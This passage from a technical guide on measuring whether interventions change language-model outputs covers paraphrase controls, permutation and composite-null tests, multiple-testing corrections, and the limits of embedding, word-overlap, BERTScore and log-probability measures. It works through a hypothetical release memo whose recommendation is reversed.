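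Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when both models answered the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models with about 50% accuracy must reach 11 percentage points to be significant if each model answers each problem once and the analysis ignores which answers belong to the same problem. Pairing the answers by problem or averaging over repeated draws lowers the threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

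*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives an upper limit on the standard error for planning a test that draws one output per prompt in each condition. If the two conditions give different answers on a share d of n prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most √(d/n), because prompts with the same answer in both conditions contribute no difference. In the study's pilot, d was 0.325. At that rate, the standard error with 527 prompts is at most 2.5 percentage points, so the test would have 80% power to detect a change in accuracy of about 7 points.

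### Harmless paraphrases as a second control

An intervention can exceed the repeat floor simply because any change to the input would. Evidence for this comes from a study of a common test for bias, in which researchers change a patient's gender in a medical question and count how often the model's answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 919 diagnosis questions for which gender should not matter. They also had a language model paraphrase one sentence of each question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap did.

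| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

For the smaller model, a gender swap changed the answer about as often as a harmless paraphrase did. The larger model changed its answers slightly more often after a gender swap (7.4%) than after a paraphrase (6.0%). The 7.4% figure alone would have greatly overstated the effect of gender, since paraphrasing changed answers almost as often.

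When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. An edit's effect will therefore look too small next to a paraphrase that changes much more of the prompt, and too large next to one that changes much less. Steering and fine-tuning don't change the prompt, so they have no edit length to match, but paraphrases still show how easily the answer changes.

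Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions that an earlier study had used to argue that models are sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of the 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved an exaggerated, "colourful" style of writing and the smaller of two Llama models. The method can detect large effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

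A null result here means only that the effect was no larger than that of the paraphrases. Some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and 100 descriptions give limited power. Running the intervention on the paraphrases as well partly solves this. Suppose it raises the chance of "hold" by 5 percentage points under all ten wordings, while the wordings differ from each other by 15 points. The effect is smaller than that of a typical rewording, but ten rises out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand.

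### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

The methods so far require a verdict for each response. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test that works on any text. The test, called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, has four steps.

1. Draw k responses in the baseline condition and k under the intervention.
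2. Compute the similarity of every pair of baseline responses, and of every pair with one response from each condition. The standard choice is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. With k = 20, there are 190 pairs within the baseline and 400 across conditions.
3. Treat the two collections of similarities as probability distributions, P₀ and P₁, and measure how far apart they are.
4. Pool the 2k responses, split them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this B times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

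The distance in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M)

where M is the average of P₀ and P₁, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) over all values x. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of random splits and c is the number of those with a distance at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is valid because, if the intervention has no effect, the observed split is as likely as any other. Step 4 shuffles whole responses because each response contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent. This shuffling needs no further calls to the model.

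In their first experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to adopt a role. They expected medical roles such as "doctor" not to shift the responses, and roles such as "comedian" or "child" to shift them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles produced a significant shift, but the other roles did in five of the eight model-role combinations. Smaller models showed no consistent pattern. Gemma-2-9B, for example, shifted significantly for three of the four medical roles and for none of the others. The test compares responses as a whole, so it would report a shift even if a comedian's reply gave the same medical advice with jokes added.

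The second experiment used requests for advice on heart disease. Some edits to the requests, such as changing the patient's name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as changing the cholesterol level, should. Rauba and colleagues calculated how often the test reported a change for each kind of edit, and used this to rank the models. Phi-3 ranked first at a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B ranked first at 5%. But the test could miss a change either because the model didn't alter its advice or because the similarity function didn't register the difference, and the experiment doesn't show which.

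The third experiment kept the prompt the same and changed the model. Only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 gave responses that differed significantly from GPT-4's. It seems unlikely that all the other models gave the same answers as GPT-4, so there may have been too few draws to detect their differences.

Rauba and colleagues state that the test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores, and their own checks show that the results depend heavily on the choice of embedding model and distance measure. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with three other embedding models. In an experiment with eight roles, two were significant under the Jensen-Shannon divergence and all eight were under an alternative measure. No role had a significant effect when the prompts were 800 tokens or longer.

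Embeddings are the wrong choice for the release memo. If an intervention changed only the two decisive tokens, the similarities between baseline and intervention memos would look much like those among the baseline memos. Rewording every memo without changing the recommendation would produce a significant result.

### Using the verdict in place of the embedding

One remedy is to keep the procedure but replace cosine similarity with *exact answer match*, which is 1 if two memos have the same verdict and 0 otherwise. Style then no longer affects the test, but the result depends on extracting the verdicts correctly.

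But this version has the same flaw as the simple excess. When every similarity is 0 or 1, the two distributions in step 3 differ only if the disagreement rate across conditions differs from the rate within the baseline. For the rise from 0.20 to 0.35, those rates are 41% and 32%, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.006. If the baseline is evenly split, the expected rates are equal and the test has almost no chance of detecting the intervention, however strong it is.

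A better test compares the shares of each verdict directly and keeps the random splits. Suppose 2 of 10 baseline memos and 8 of 10 intervention memos advise holding the release. Of the 184,756 ways to divide the 20 memos into two groups of ten, 4,252 separate the verdicts at least this unevenly, and that fraction is the p-value, 0.023. For two verdicts, this is the same as Fisher's exact test.

Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the MedPerturb questions. They drew ten yes-or-no answers per prompt in each condition, computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers, and averaged it over the 100 patients. They then shuffled each patient's answers between the two conditions. Patients whose 20 answers all agreed could not affect the result, so each test depended on between 7 and 80 of the patients.

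Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrases. Exact answers and a good measurement of the variation between repeated samples can therefore show that an edit affects the answer, but they do not show that it has a greater effect than a harmless rewording.

### Building harmless rewording into the null hypothesis

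A test of whether two distributions are exactly equal will detect almost any change if the sample is large enough. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It answered yes 87.0% of the time when the question used "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it used "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 responses to each question, the p-value was practically zero, so the difference is real, but nobody would want an audit to report it.

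They replace the usual null hypothesis, "the two rates are equal", with a *composite null*: the new rate equals that of at least one harmless rewording. The researcher lists acceptable paraphrases, samples m of them, and collects r responses to each and to the test question. If p̂ⱼ is the observed rate for paraphrase j and p̂′ the rate for the test question, the test statistic is

T = minⱼ |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

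which is the distance to the nearest paraphrase. The test reports a change if T exceeds a threshold ε.

Suppose the original request for a release memo produces a "hold" rate of 0.20, and ten harmless rewordings produce rates from 0.14 to 0.31. With a threshold of 0.05, a rate of 0.35 under the intervention would not count as a change, because it is only 0.04 from the rate for the nearest rewording. It probably would have counted as a change in an ordinary comparison with the original wording.

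Too few paraphrases may leave gaps in the range of acceptable rates, but adding paraphrases with r fixed makes it more likely that one inaccurate estimate will land near the test rate by chance and hide a real change. Acharyya and colleagues first estimate the range from a small pilot, with 20 paraphrases and 50 responses to each. They then search for the combination of m, r and ε with the highest guaranteed average power that fits the budget and keeps the false alarm rate below a set level.

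In their main experiment, the acceptable paraphrases varied Fisher's title and the form of his name, and described him as a statistician or biostatistician. The test greatly reduced the unwanted reports about punctuation. It readily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough responses, the subtler change to "geneticist". The main obstacle is cost. The experiment used about 20 million responses, and guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 10% required at least 2 million. This was affordable, at about $200 and 100 hours on one processor, because the responses were short yes-or-no answers from a small model. Generating 20 million memos would cost far more. The mathematics also assumes that the acceptable rates are spread evenly over their range, which was not true in this experiment.

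Setting the tolerance directly takes less work. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which both models answer one prompt at a time and a scoring function rates the behaviour of interest in each response. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, then in effect bets that the two models differ by more than the tolerance. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and reports a change if the wealth passes 20 (for a 5% significance level). If the difference is within the tolerance, the bets don't increase the wealth on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop early, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

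For most intervention studies, a fixed tolerance seems more practical than the full composite test. Running a small set of paraphrases in both conditions can show what tolerance is reasonable.

### Many prompts and many tests

Repeated draws from one prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general. Suppose we draw 10 responses to each of 100 prompts in each condition, and the intervention turns every "release" into "hold" on five prompts but has no effect on the rest. A test that treats the 1,000 responses in each condition as independent would give overwhelming evidence of a change, which is correct for those five prompts. But to test whether the intervention makes "hold" more common across requests of this kind, we need to count prompts instead of responses. Five prompts changed, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0625.

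The solution is to make the prompt the unit of analysis. One way is to calculate the difference for each prompt and base the standard error on how much these differences vary. Another is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random samples of whole prompts, drawn with replacement. Prompts that share material should stay together. The 60 questions in *Labels, Sources and Routes* had only 57 distinct premises, so Satla and Nagaraj resampled premises. The calculation of 796 observations in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* assumed independent observations, so the study treated it as a rough guide. Its final analysis grouped repeated responses by prompt.

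Testing many interventions, prompts or outcomes makes at least one false positive more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Three common corrections can give quite different results, for example when five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.039 and 0.30.

| Correction | Rule at the 5% level | Significant results |
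|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | compare every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01 | 1 |
| Holm | compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stop at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | find the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/5, and accept everything up to it | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false positive, but Holm finds every significant result that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits a broad search for side effects where someone will check each finding afterwards, while Holm is safer if a single significant result would block a release.

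All three depend on which tests belong to the same family. One result in Satla and Nagaraj had an unadjusted p-value of 0.026. Its adjusted value was 0.054 when the family contained all 1,770 planned tests and 0.037 when it contained only the 1,053 with enough usable answers. The result was significant only with the smaller family, so the definition of the family belongs in the written plan, along with the rule for what counts as a changed answer.

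## Comparing texts by word overlap and embeddings

The detectors that take the least compute compare two responses only as texts. They don't need the model's probabilities or a second model to judge the answer, and they return one number to compare with a threshold. Embedding similarity was a poor choice of measure for a permutation test on the release memo. The similarity scores themselves cause the problem, so a better statistical test won't fix it.

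### Four measures

*Jaccard distance* treats each text as the set of distinct tokens in it. For two sets A and B, it is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where |A ∩ B| is the number of tokens that occur in both texts and |A ∪ B| the number that occur in either. It registers which words a text uses and ignores their order and how often they occur. *Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so it does register order.

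Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. An *encoder*, the model that produces embeddings, compresses each whole response into one vector, and the distance reflects the differences that training made the encoder sensitive to. These vary between encoders, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* points out. For example, an encoder trained to place paraphrases close together may still place a question far from its correct answer.

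*BERTScore* gives each token its own vector, which depends on the surrounding text. For each token in one response, it finds the most similar token in the other and records their cosine similarity. It averages these values, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages. Synonyms and words that have moved therefore count as near matches.

The last lines of the release memo are short enough to calculate the Jaccard distance by hand. If each word is a token, the original ending has 14 distinct tokens.

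| Compared with the original ending | Words in both | Words in either | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed ending | 12 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Reworded ending | 1 | 31 | 0.97 |

The reworded ending shares only one token with the original, "4.2". The reversed version is even closer to the original when the whole memo is compared. If the original has 200 distinct tokens and the four swapped words occur nowhere else, the two versions share 198 of 202 tokens, a Jaccard distance of 0.02. If "now" and "not" also occur in the background paragraphs, swapping them in the recommendation changes neither set, and Jaccard distance registers only the change from "minor" to "major". Edit distance registers both changes, but because it counts changed words, it also places the reversed memo far closer to the original than the reworded one.

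### How length dilutes a change

Many encoders compute a text's embedding by *mean pooling*, which averages the vectors of its tokens. A small change in a long text therefore barely changes the embedding, even though embeddings are meant to capture more than wording.

Let m be the average of n token vectors. If k of the vectors change, and d is the average difference between their new and old values, the new embedding is

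m′ = m + (k/n)d

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the part of d that points along m hardly matters. The perpendicular part, d⊥, turns the embedding through an angle θ of about (k/n)|d⊥|/|m|. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so

cosine distance ≈ ½ (k/n)² (|d⊥|/|m|)²

In the reversed memo, n is 400 and k is 2. If the perpendicular part of the difference is twice as long as m, the distance is ½ × 0.005² × 2² = 0.00005, so the cosine similarity is 0.99995. Because k/n is squared, doubling the memo's length would divide the distance by four.

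Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, found a similar result in real text. They replaced one word in each of 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, averaging about 46 words, with either a synonym or a random word. With mean pooling, similarity scores for synonyms and random words were almost the same. The average shift needed to turn one set of scores into the other was about 0.00006.

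The derivation leaves out the fact that, in a modern encoder, every token's vector depends on the other tokens. Changing "now" to "not" can also move the vectors of "should", "release" and words further away, so the effective k may be much larger than 2. Some encoders also use the vector of one special token instead of an average. The figure of 0.00005 therefore illustrates dilution but doesn't predict the value for any particular encoder.

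Even when one token affects many others, the embedding may change in ways that have little to do with meaning. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted a single word into Dutch and English texts, either a negation ("not" or "niet") or an article such as "the", which should not change the meaning. One encoder, GroNLP, separated the two kinds of insertion almost perfectly on Dutch descriptions of job skills, nearly all of which had ten tokens or fewer. With FastText, an older method, embeddings moved less for the negation than for the article. MPNET embeddings sometimes moved drastically for either, apparently because the insertion shifted the positions of the later tokens.

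Embeddings can also miss the change because encoders cut off text beyond their maximum input length. The release memo's recommendation comes at the end, so an encoder that processes only the first 256 tokens would give the original and reversed memos identical embeddings.

### Negations, numbers and weakened obligations

Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because encoders also struggle with single sentences. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight encoders on a public collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. An automatic tool negated the first sentence in each pair, and Cao checked whether each encoder placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

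| Human rating of the original pair | Negation was closer | Partner was closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (little in common) | 99.27% | 0.73% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 51.57% | 48.43% |
| 0.8 to 1 (paraphrases) | 22.75% | 77.25% |

The first row is expected because a sentence has more in common with its negation than with an unrelated sentence. In the last row, which matters most here, the negation scored higher than even a close paraphrase more than a fifth of the time. In one example, with the encoder gte-base, the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a similarity of 0.82 with its paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. That paraphrase kept several of the original words, so a thorough rewrite would probably score even lower. Cao notes that the human rating scale itself gives high scores mainly for a shared topic.

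*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the encoder SONAR to compare versions of a sentence about research grants that is over 40 words long. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. A harmless addition can therefore move an embedding further than a reversal of meaning, although this is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem.

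Other changes may be even harder to detect with embeddings than negation. Frias tested a check from a working AI agent system that was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. The check compared embeddings and raised the alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. The 56 altered instructions had similarities from 0.832 to 0.9997, so the check approved all of them, along with all 15 faithful rewrites.

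Frias also calculated the *AUROC* for each kind of alteration. This is the chance that a randomly chosen altered instruction has a larger distance than a randomly chosen faithful rewrite. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every altered instruction has a smaller distance than every faithful rewrite.

| Alteration | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
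| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

These sets are small, but the result is worrying for anyone comparing long answers, which may differ only in a dose, a deadline or the strength of a recommendation.

### Long documents and the SAGE benchmark

On long documents, word overlap can look better than embeddings. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, compared five commercial encoders with four older measures, including Jaccard similarity. One test inserted meaningless filler equal to 15%, 50% or 100% of a document's length, or removed 15%, 50% or 90% of its tokens. If p is the proportion inserted or removed, the similarity should ideally be

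1 − p/(1 + p)

and a measure's score is one minus its average error. Jaccard similarity scored 0.905, and the best encoders scored 0.794.

A measure scores well on this test if it tracks how much text changed, which is the wrong aim for detecting a small change that alters the answer. The test's smallest alteration would affect 60 tokens of the release memo. For a two-token change (p = 0.005), the formula gives an ideal similarity of 0.995, so a measure with a perfect score would rate the reversed memo as almost identical to the original.

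In another SAGE test, a measure had to rate typing errors as the smallest change to a text, summarizing as a larger one, and altering the meaning as the largest. No measure scored above 0.333 out of 1, and one encoder scored 0.011. However, the alterations of meaning included shuffling all the sentences or words, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the measures detect reversed answers.

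### Why no threshold works

A detector based on distance reports a change when the distance exceeds a threshold. Suppose the reversed memo is 0.00005 from the original and the reworded memo is 0.05 away. The detector reports both memos if the threshold is below 0.00005, neither if it is above 0.05, and only the reworded memo if it is in between, which is the opposite of what it should do. Reporting small distances instead would not help, because the detector would then report a change between identical memos.

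Frias found that faithfully rewriting a text moved its embedding further than reversing it did in all 180 comparisons, which covered nine encoder set-ups and 20 original texts. The rewrites moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. But the rewrites replaced nearly all of the words, while the reversals kept most of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with similar word overlap, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the two best encoders had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90.

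Some encoders' scores reflect reversals, but word overlap affects the scores more. The best threshold differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs by a median of 0.264 in cosine similarity. Frias also tried five common thresholds and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and one minus the false alarm rate. The median was 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the highest was 0.700. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used ten pairs in each category and a single annotator.

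*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for this difficulty. Encoders for search must place a text close to the topics it mentions. Under idealised assumptions, the embedding of a text that combines two ideas is then roughly the sum of their vectors, scaled to length 1. Addition ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get nearly the same embedding. Ralev and colleagues conclude that any fixed similarity threshold will either accept some pair of nearly identical sentences with different meanings or reject some paraphrase. Their argument adapts a proof about image-and-text encoders and is informal for text, so it is more an explanation of the difficulty than a proof of a limit.

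### BERTScore as a measure of influence

BERTScore keeps a vector for each token instead of compressing the whole response into one, but it still averages the similarities at the end. Suppose the reversed memo has 400 tokens, of which 398 match perfectly, "major" has a similarity of 0.8 with its best match and "not" has 0.6. The average is (398 + 0.8 + 0.6)/400, or 0.9985. Ralev and colleagues tested MaxSim, which does the same matching in one direction, on sentences altered by negation, word order or spatial relation. MaxSim gave these sentences scores close to those of identical ones. A small neural network that took the full grid of token similarities as input, and so could learn where the mismatches occurred, was much better at telling altered sentences from identical ones.

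Researchers nevertheless use BERTScore to measure how much an intervention changed a response. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) used it to test a method that ranks the sentences in a document by their influence on the response. They removed the top-ranked sentences, had the model answer again, and compared the new response with the original. A lower BERTScore meant that the removed sentences had mattered more. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

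| Sentences removed | Chosen by the method | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.803 |
| 3 | 0.421 | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.407 | 0.703 |

The gap between the columns is good evidence that the method finds influential sentences, but it doesn't show how many answers changed. Removing the chosen sentence lowered the average log probability of the original response by 0.521 per token. Removing a random sentence lowered it by only 0.024, yet the BERTScore still fell to 0.803. Much of that drop may be rewording or variation between runs, and there is no way to tell without scores from repeated runs on the same input. BERTScore can rank interventions by their average effect on the text, but a low score for one response is weak evidence that the answer changed.

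### Testing the repairs

One fix is to compare sentences instead of whole responses. The detector pairs each sentence with the closest one in the other response and reports the largest distance between any pair, so unchanged sentences don't reduce the result. In "The team should now release version 4.2", one word in seven changes. With the same ratio of 2 as before, the formula gives a distance of about 0.04, roughly 800 times the distance for the whole memo.

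Comparing sentence by sentence solves dilution but doesn't change the order of the distances. The SONAR example and Cao's tests already used single sentences. Sentences are also harder to pair when a rewrite merges them, as the reworded memo does with the last three. Extracted claims are similarly hard to align. Sentence comparison is most useful when an intervention leaves most sentences unchanged, and then an ordinary diff finds the changed ones without embeddings.

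Embedding only the extracted answer excludes the surrounding text from the comparison. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) supports the general idea. It tested ways to tell whether two stored facts concerned the same person, using 50 people called John with different surnames. Embedding just the subject and the relation separated identical items from similar ones more clearly than embedding a full sentence.

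For the release memo, however, "release" and "do not release" may still have similar embeddings. Once a researcher has assigned each memo a verdict from a fixed list, comparing the verdicts directly is simpler and more reliable. Embeddings could help with open-ended answers, for instance by grouping "the database failed first" with "it began with a database fault", if someone checks the groups for differences in negations and numbers.

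Cao's method gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations in a set of examples, without changing the encoder's parameters as other repairs do. On the paraphrase test, this raised average accuracy from 77.25% to 81.93%, but the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test with three options, which mixed negations and antonyms, the same weights raised accuracy only from 58.64% to 61.02%. Learning new weights from 200 examples of the harder test raised it from 59.22% to 73.74%. The method takes little compute, but it works best on the kind of change in its training examples and still makes many errors.

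Further training can have a larger effect. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) trained encoders to find arguments that support or attack a given claim. Before training, 39.7% of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Training reduced this to 2%. On another dataset, though, the share of retrieved arguments that took the right side on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, because the trained encoder relied too heavily on words such as "supports" and "refutes".

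Adding off-topic examples and artificially reversed arguments to the training data partly fixed this for Qwen, but two smaller encoders became worse at telling the sides apart when trained on more varied data. Ralev and colleagues similarly found that training on sentences with small changes in meaning reduced search quality by 8% to 9% for three encoders and by 40% for a fourth.

Poorer search results would not matter much in a detector used for nothing else, but a bigger concern is that the gains may not carry over to new texts. When Frias replaced the encoder in the agent system's check with the one that had done best in the controlled tests, balanced accuracy was 0.433 on separately written texts. A version that took word overlap into account reached 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the separately written texts. Sparacino and colleagues tested short arguments and Cao tested single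 sentences, so neither result shows that a trained encoder would work on 400-token responses.

The distance-to-distance ratio of Qureshi and colleagues avoids averaging. It compares the two texts position by position, before and after a language model has processed them:

DDR = (largest distance between input vectors) / (largest distance between output vectors)

The distance between two vectors is √(2(1 − s)), where s is their cosine similarity. Taking the largest value means that two changed tokens still affect the result when the other 398 are unchanged. The ratio separated synonyms from random words far more clearly than mean pooling did, whether one, two or three words were replaced.

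However, a random word is much easier to spot than a reversal. One test sentence became "Police treasure than relations with the business community", which is ungrammatical, whereas "should not release" reads normally. The ratio may therefore partly measure how odd the new word is. It also requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, so it could compare the original memo with the reversed one but not with the reworded one. Inserting a single "not" would misalign every later token.

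### Where these measures still help

Embeddings are good at recognising what a text is about. In SAGE's clustering test, which sorted documents into known topics, the five encoders scored between 0.387 and 0.483, and the best older measure scored 0.209. Embeddings can therefore screen thousands of responses for broad shifts, such as a steered model that stops discussing the release and starts discussing the company's history. Measuring how far apart repeated baseline responses usually are in the embedding space gives a sensible threshold, and any intervention response that lies further away than nearly all of them should be inspected. Resampling studies also use embedding similarity to pick out replacement sentences that differ from the original.

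Screening can pick out responses to read because their distance is large, but it can't justify skipping the rest, since the reversed memo would be among them.

Word-level comparison is useful when two responses are identical or nearly so. If they are identical, nobody needs to read the second one. If they differ by a handful of tokens, a reader can immediately see changes like "minor → major" and "now → not" in a list of the differences.

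## Scoring the original response under the intervention

Besides comparing the two finished texts, anyone who can run the model can measure how probable the original response is under the intervention. If "now" in the memo's recommendation becomes much less probable, the drop at that token is the same size whether the memo has 40 tokens or 4,000.

### One pass over a fixed text

In *teacher forcing*, a researcher gives the model the request followed by the whole baseline response and records the probability of each response token given everything before it. The researcher does this once without the intervention and once with it.

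*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that a single pass covers the whole supplied answer. Scoring the 400-token memo therefore takes one pass, whereas writing it takes 400 steps. Scoring involves no randomness, so repeated scores differ only through rounding. The method needs software that returns probabilities for text the user supplies, which many commercial services don't offer.

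Let p₀ be a probability in the baseline condition and p₁ the same probability under the intervention. For the t-th token of the response, rₜ, the drop is

dₜ = log p₀(rₜ) − log p₁(rₜ)

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a drop of 0.69 nats halves the probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the *total log-probability drop* is the sum of the dₜ. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the per-token average.

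The drop covers only the token that the response contains. The KL divergence, familiar from the Jensen-Shannon formula, covers every token v on the model's list at that position:

KLₜ = Σᵥ p₀(v) log(p₀(v) / p₁(v))

This is the average drop over the tokens that the model could have written there in the baseline condition. It is never negative, although dₜ is negative for a token that becomes more probable. The total drop, averaged over many baseline responses, equals the KL divergence between the two conditions' distributions of whole responses. This average is therefore a sound measure of how much the model's behaviour changed, but it doesn't separate changes in wording from changes in the answer.

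Some software returns only the most probable tokens, and KL divergence is undefined if a token on the baseline list is missing from the other list. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) keeps ten tokens and rescales their probabilities. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is still defined in that case and has an upper limit, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average.

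The *answer margin* compares two candidate answers, A and B:

m = log p(A) − log p(B)

To compare two candidate answers, A and B, subtract the log probability of B from that of A, both with and without the intervention. If the difference goes from positive to negative, the model's preference has switched from A to B. For the question of which continent Kenya is in, A might be "Africa" and B "Asia". Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *From Parameters to Answers* to study edits to a model's activations. They divided each log probability by the candidate's length in tokens, so that longer names were not at a disadvantage, and compared each edit with eight random edits of the same size.

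### A decisive token against a change of style

A hypothetical intervention on the release memo affects only the recommendation. It lowers the probability of "now" from 0.90 to 0.05, and "not" has the remaining probability in both conditions. The log probability of "now" falls by log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89 nats. A second hypothetical intervention affects only the style. Each of the 400 tokens loses 0.03 nats, about 3% of its probability. "Not" also loses 3%, and the lost probability goes to a harmless alternative such as "go" (as in "should go ahead and release").

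| Measure | Decisive change | Change of style |
|---|---|---|
| Total drop | 2.89 | 12.00 |
| Average drop per token | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Largest drop | 2.89 | 0.03 |
| Margin of "now" over "not" | 2.20 to −2.94 | 2.20 to 2.20 |

The total and the average are both about four times as large for the change of style as for the reversal. Increases at other tokens can also cancel a decisive drop. If the first intervention made each of 100 other tokens 0.03 nats more probable, the total would be −0.11, which would indicate that the original memo had become slightly more likely.

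The largest drop gives the right order here, but style can cause large drops too. An intervention that makes memos open with "We" might lower the probability of the original first word from 0.90 to 0.01, a drop of 4.50 nats in log probability. A list of the largest drops helps a person find places to read, but they still have to decide whether each token matters. The margin gives the right result in both cases, but the researcher has to know the two candidate answers and where they would appear.

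*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have a low average loss on the correct answer and still output a wrong one. (Loss is the negative log probability of a token, and *perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss.) The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose a model can copy any prefix of some infinite string with certainty. Then, for every large enough length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, and the average loss on the correct copy of that string approaches zero as the length grows. This happens because a wrong token adds only a limited amount to the total loss, which is then divided by the length. In the experiments, the first string was all 0s and the second ended in a single 1. The proof assumes greedy decoding and a common type of position encoding.

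One option is to average over fewer tokens. LongPPL, a measure for models with long inputs, counts only tokens that are much easier to predict with the full context than with a short excerpt. But *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skipped texts with fewer than ten such tokens, after finding that they often gave unstable results. A memo with two decisive tokens could easily be skipped too.

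### Few positions change, but which ones matter?

In *Sparse but Critical*, a team at Alibaba compared a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They scored both versions at each position of the trained model's responses to competition maths problems. The divergence between the two versions was near zero at over 83% of positions after one training method, and at over 98% after a more restrictive method. Fine-tuning on example solutions changed far more positions.

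The team then let the original model write, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence passed a threshold. With the more restrictive method, replacing about 38 tokens per response (under 4%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy to about 8%.

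This is strong evidence that a small set of positions accounted for most of the effect on accuracy, but it doesn't show that each of them was decisive. At around 30% of the high-divergence positions, both models ranked the same token first, and many substituted tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. Divergence narrows 400 positions to a short list, but the list will usually include harmless tokens.

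### What forcing the text hides

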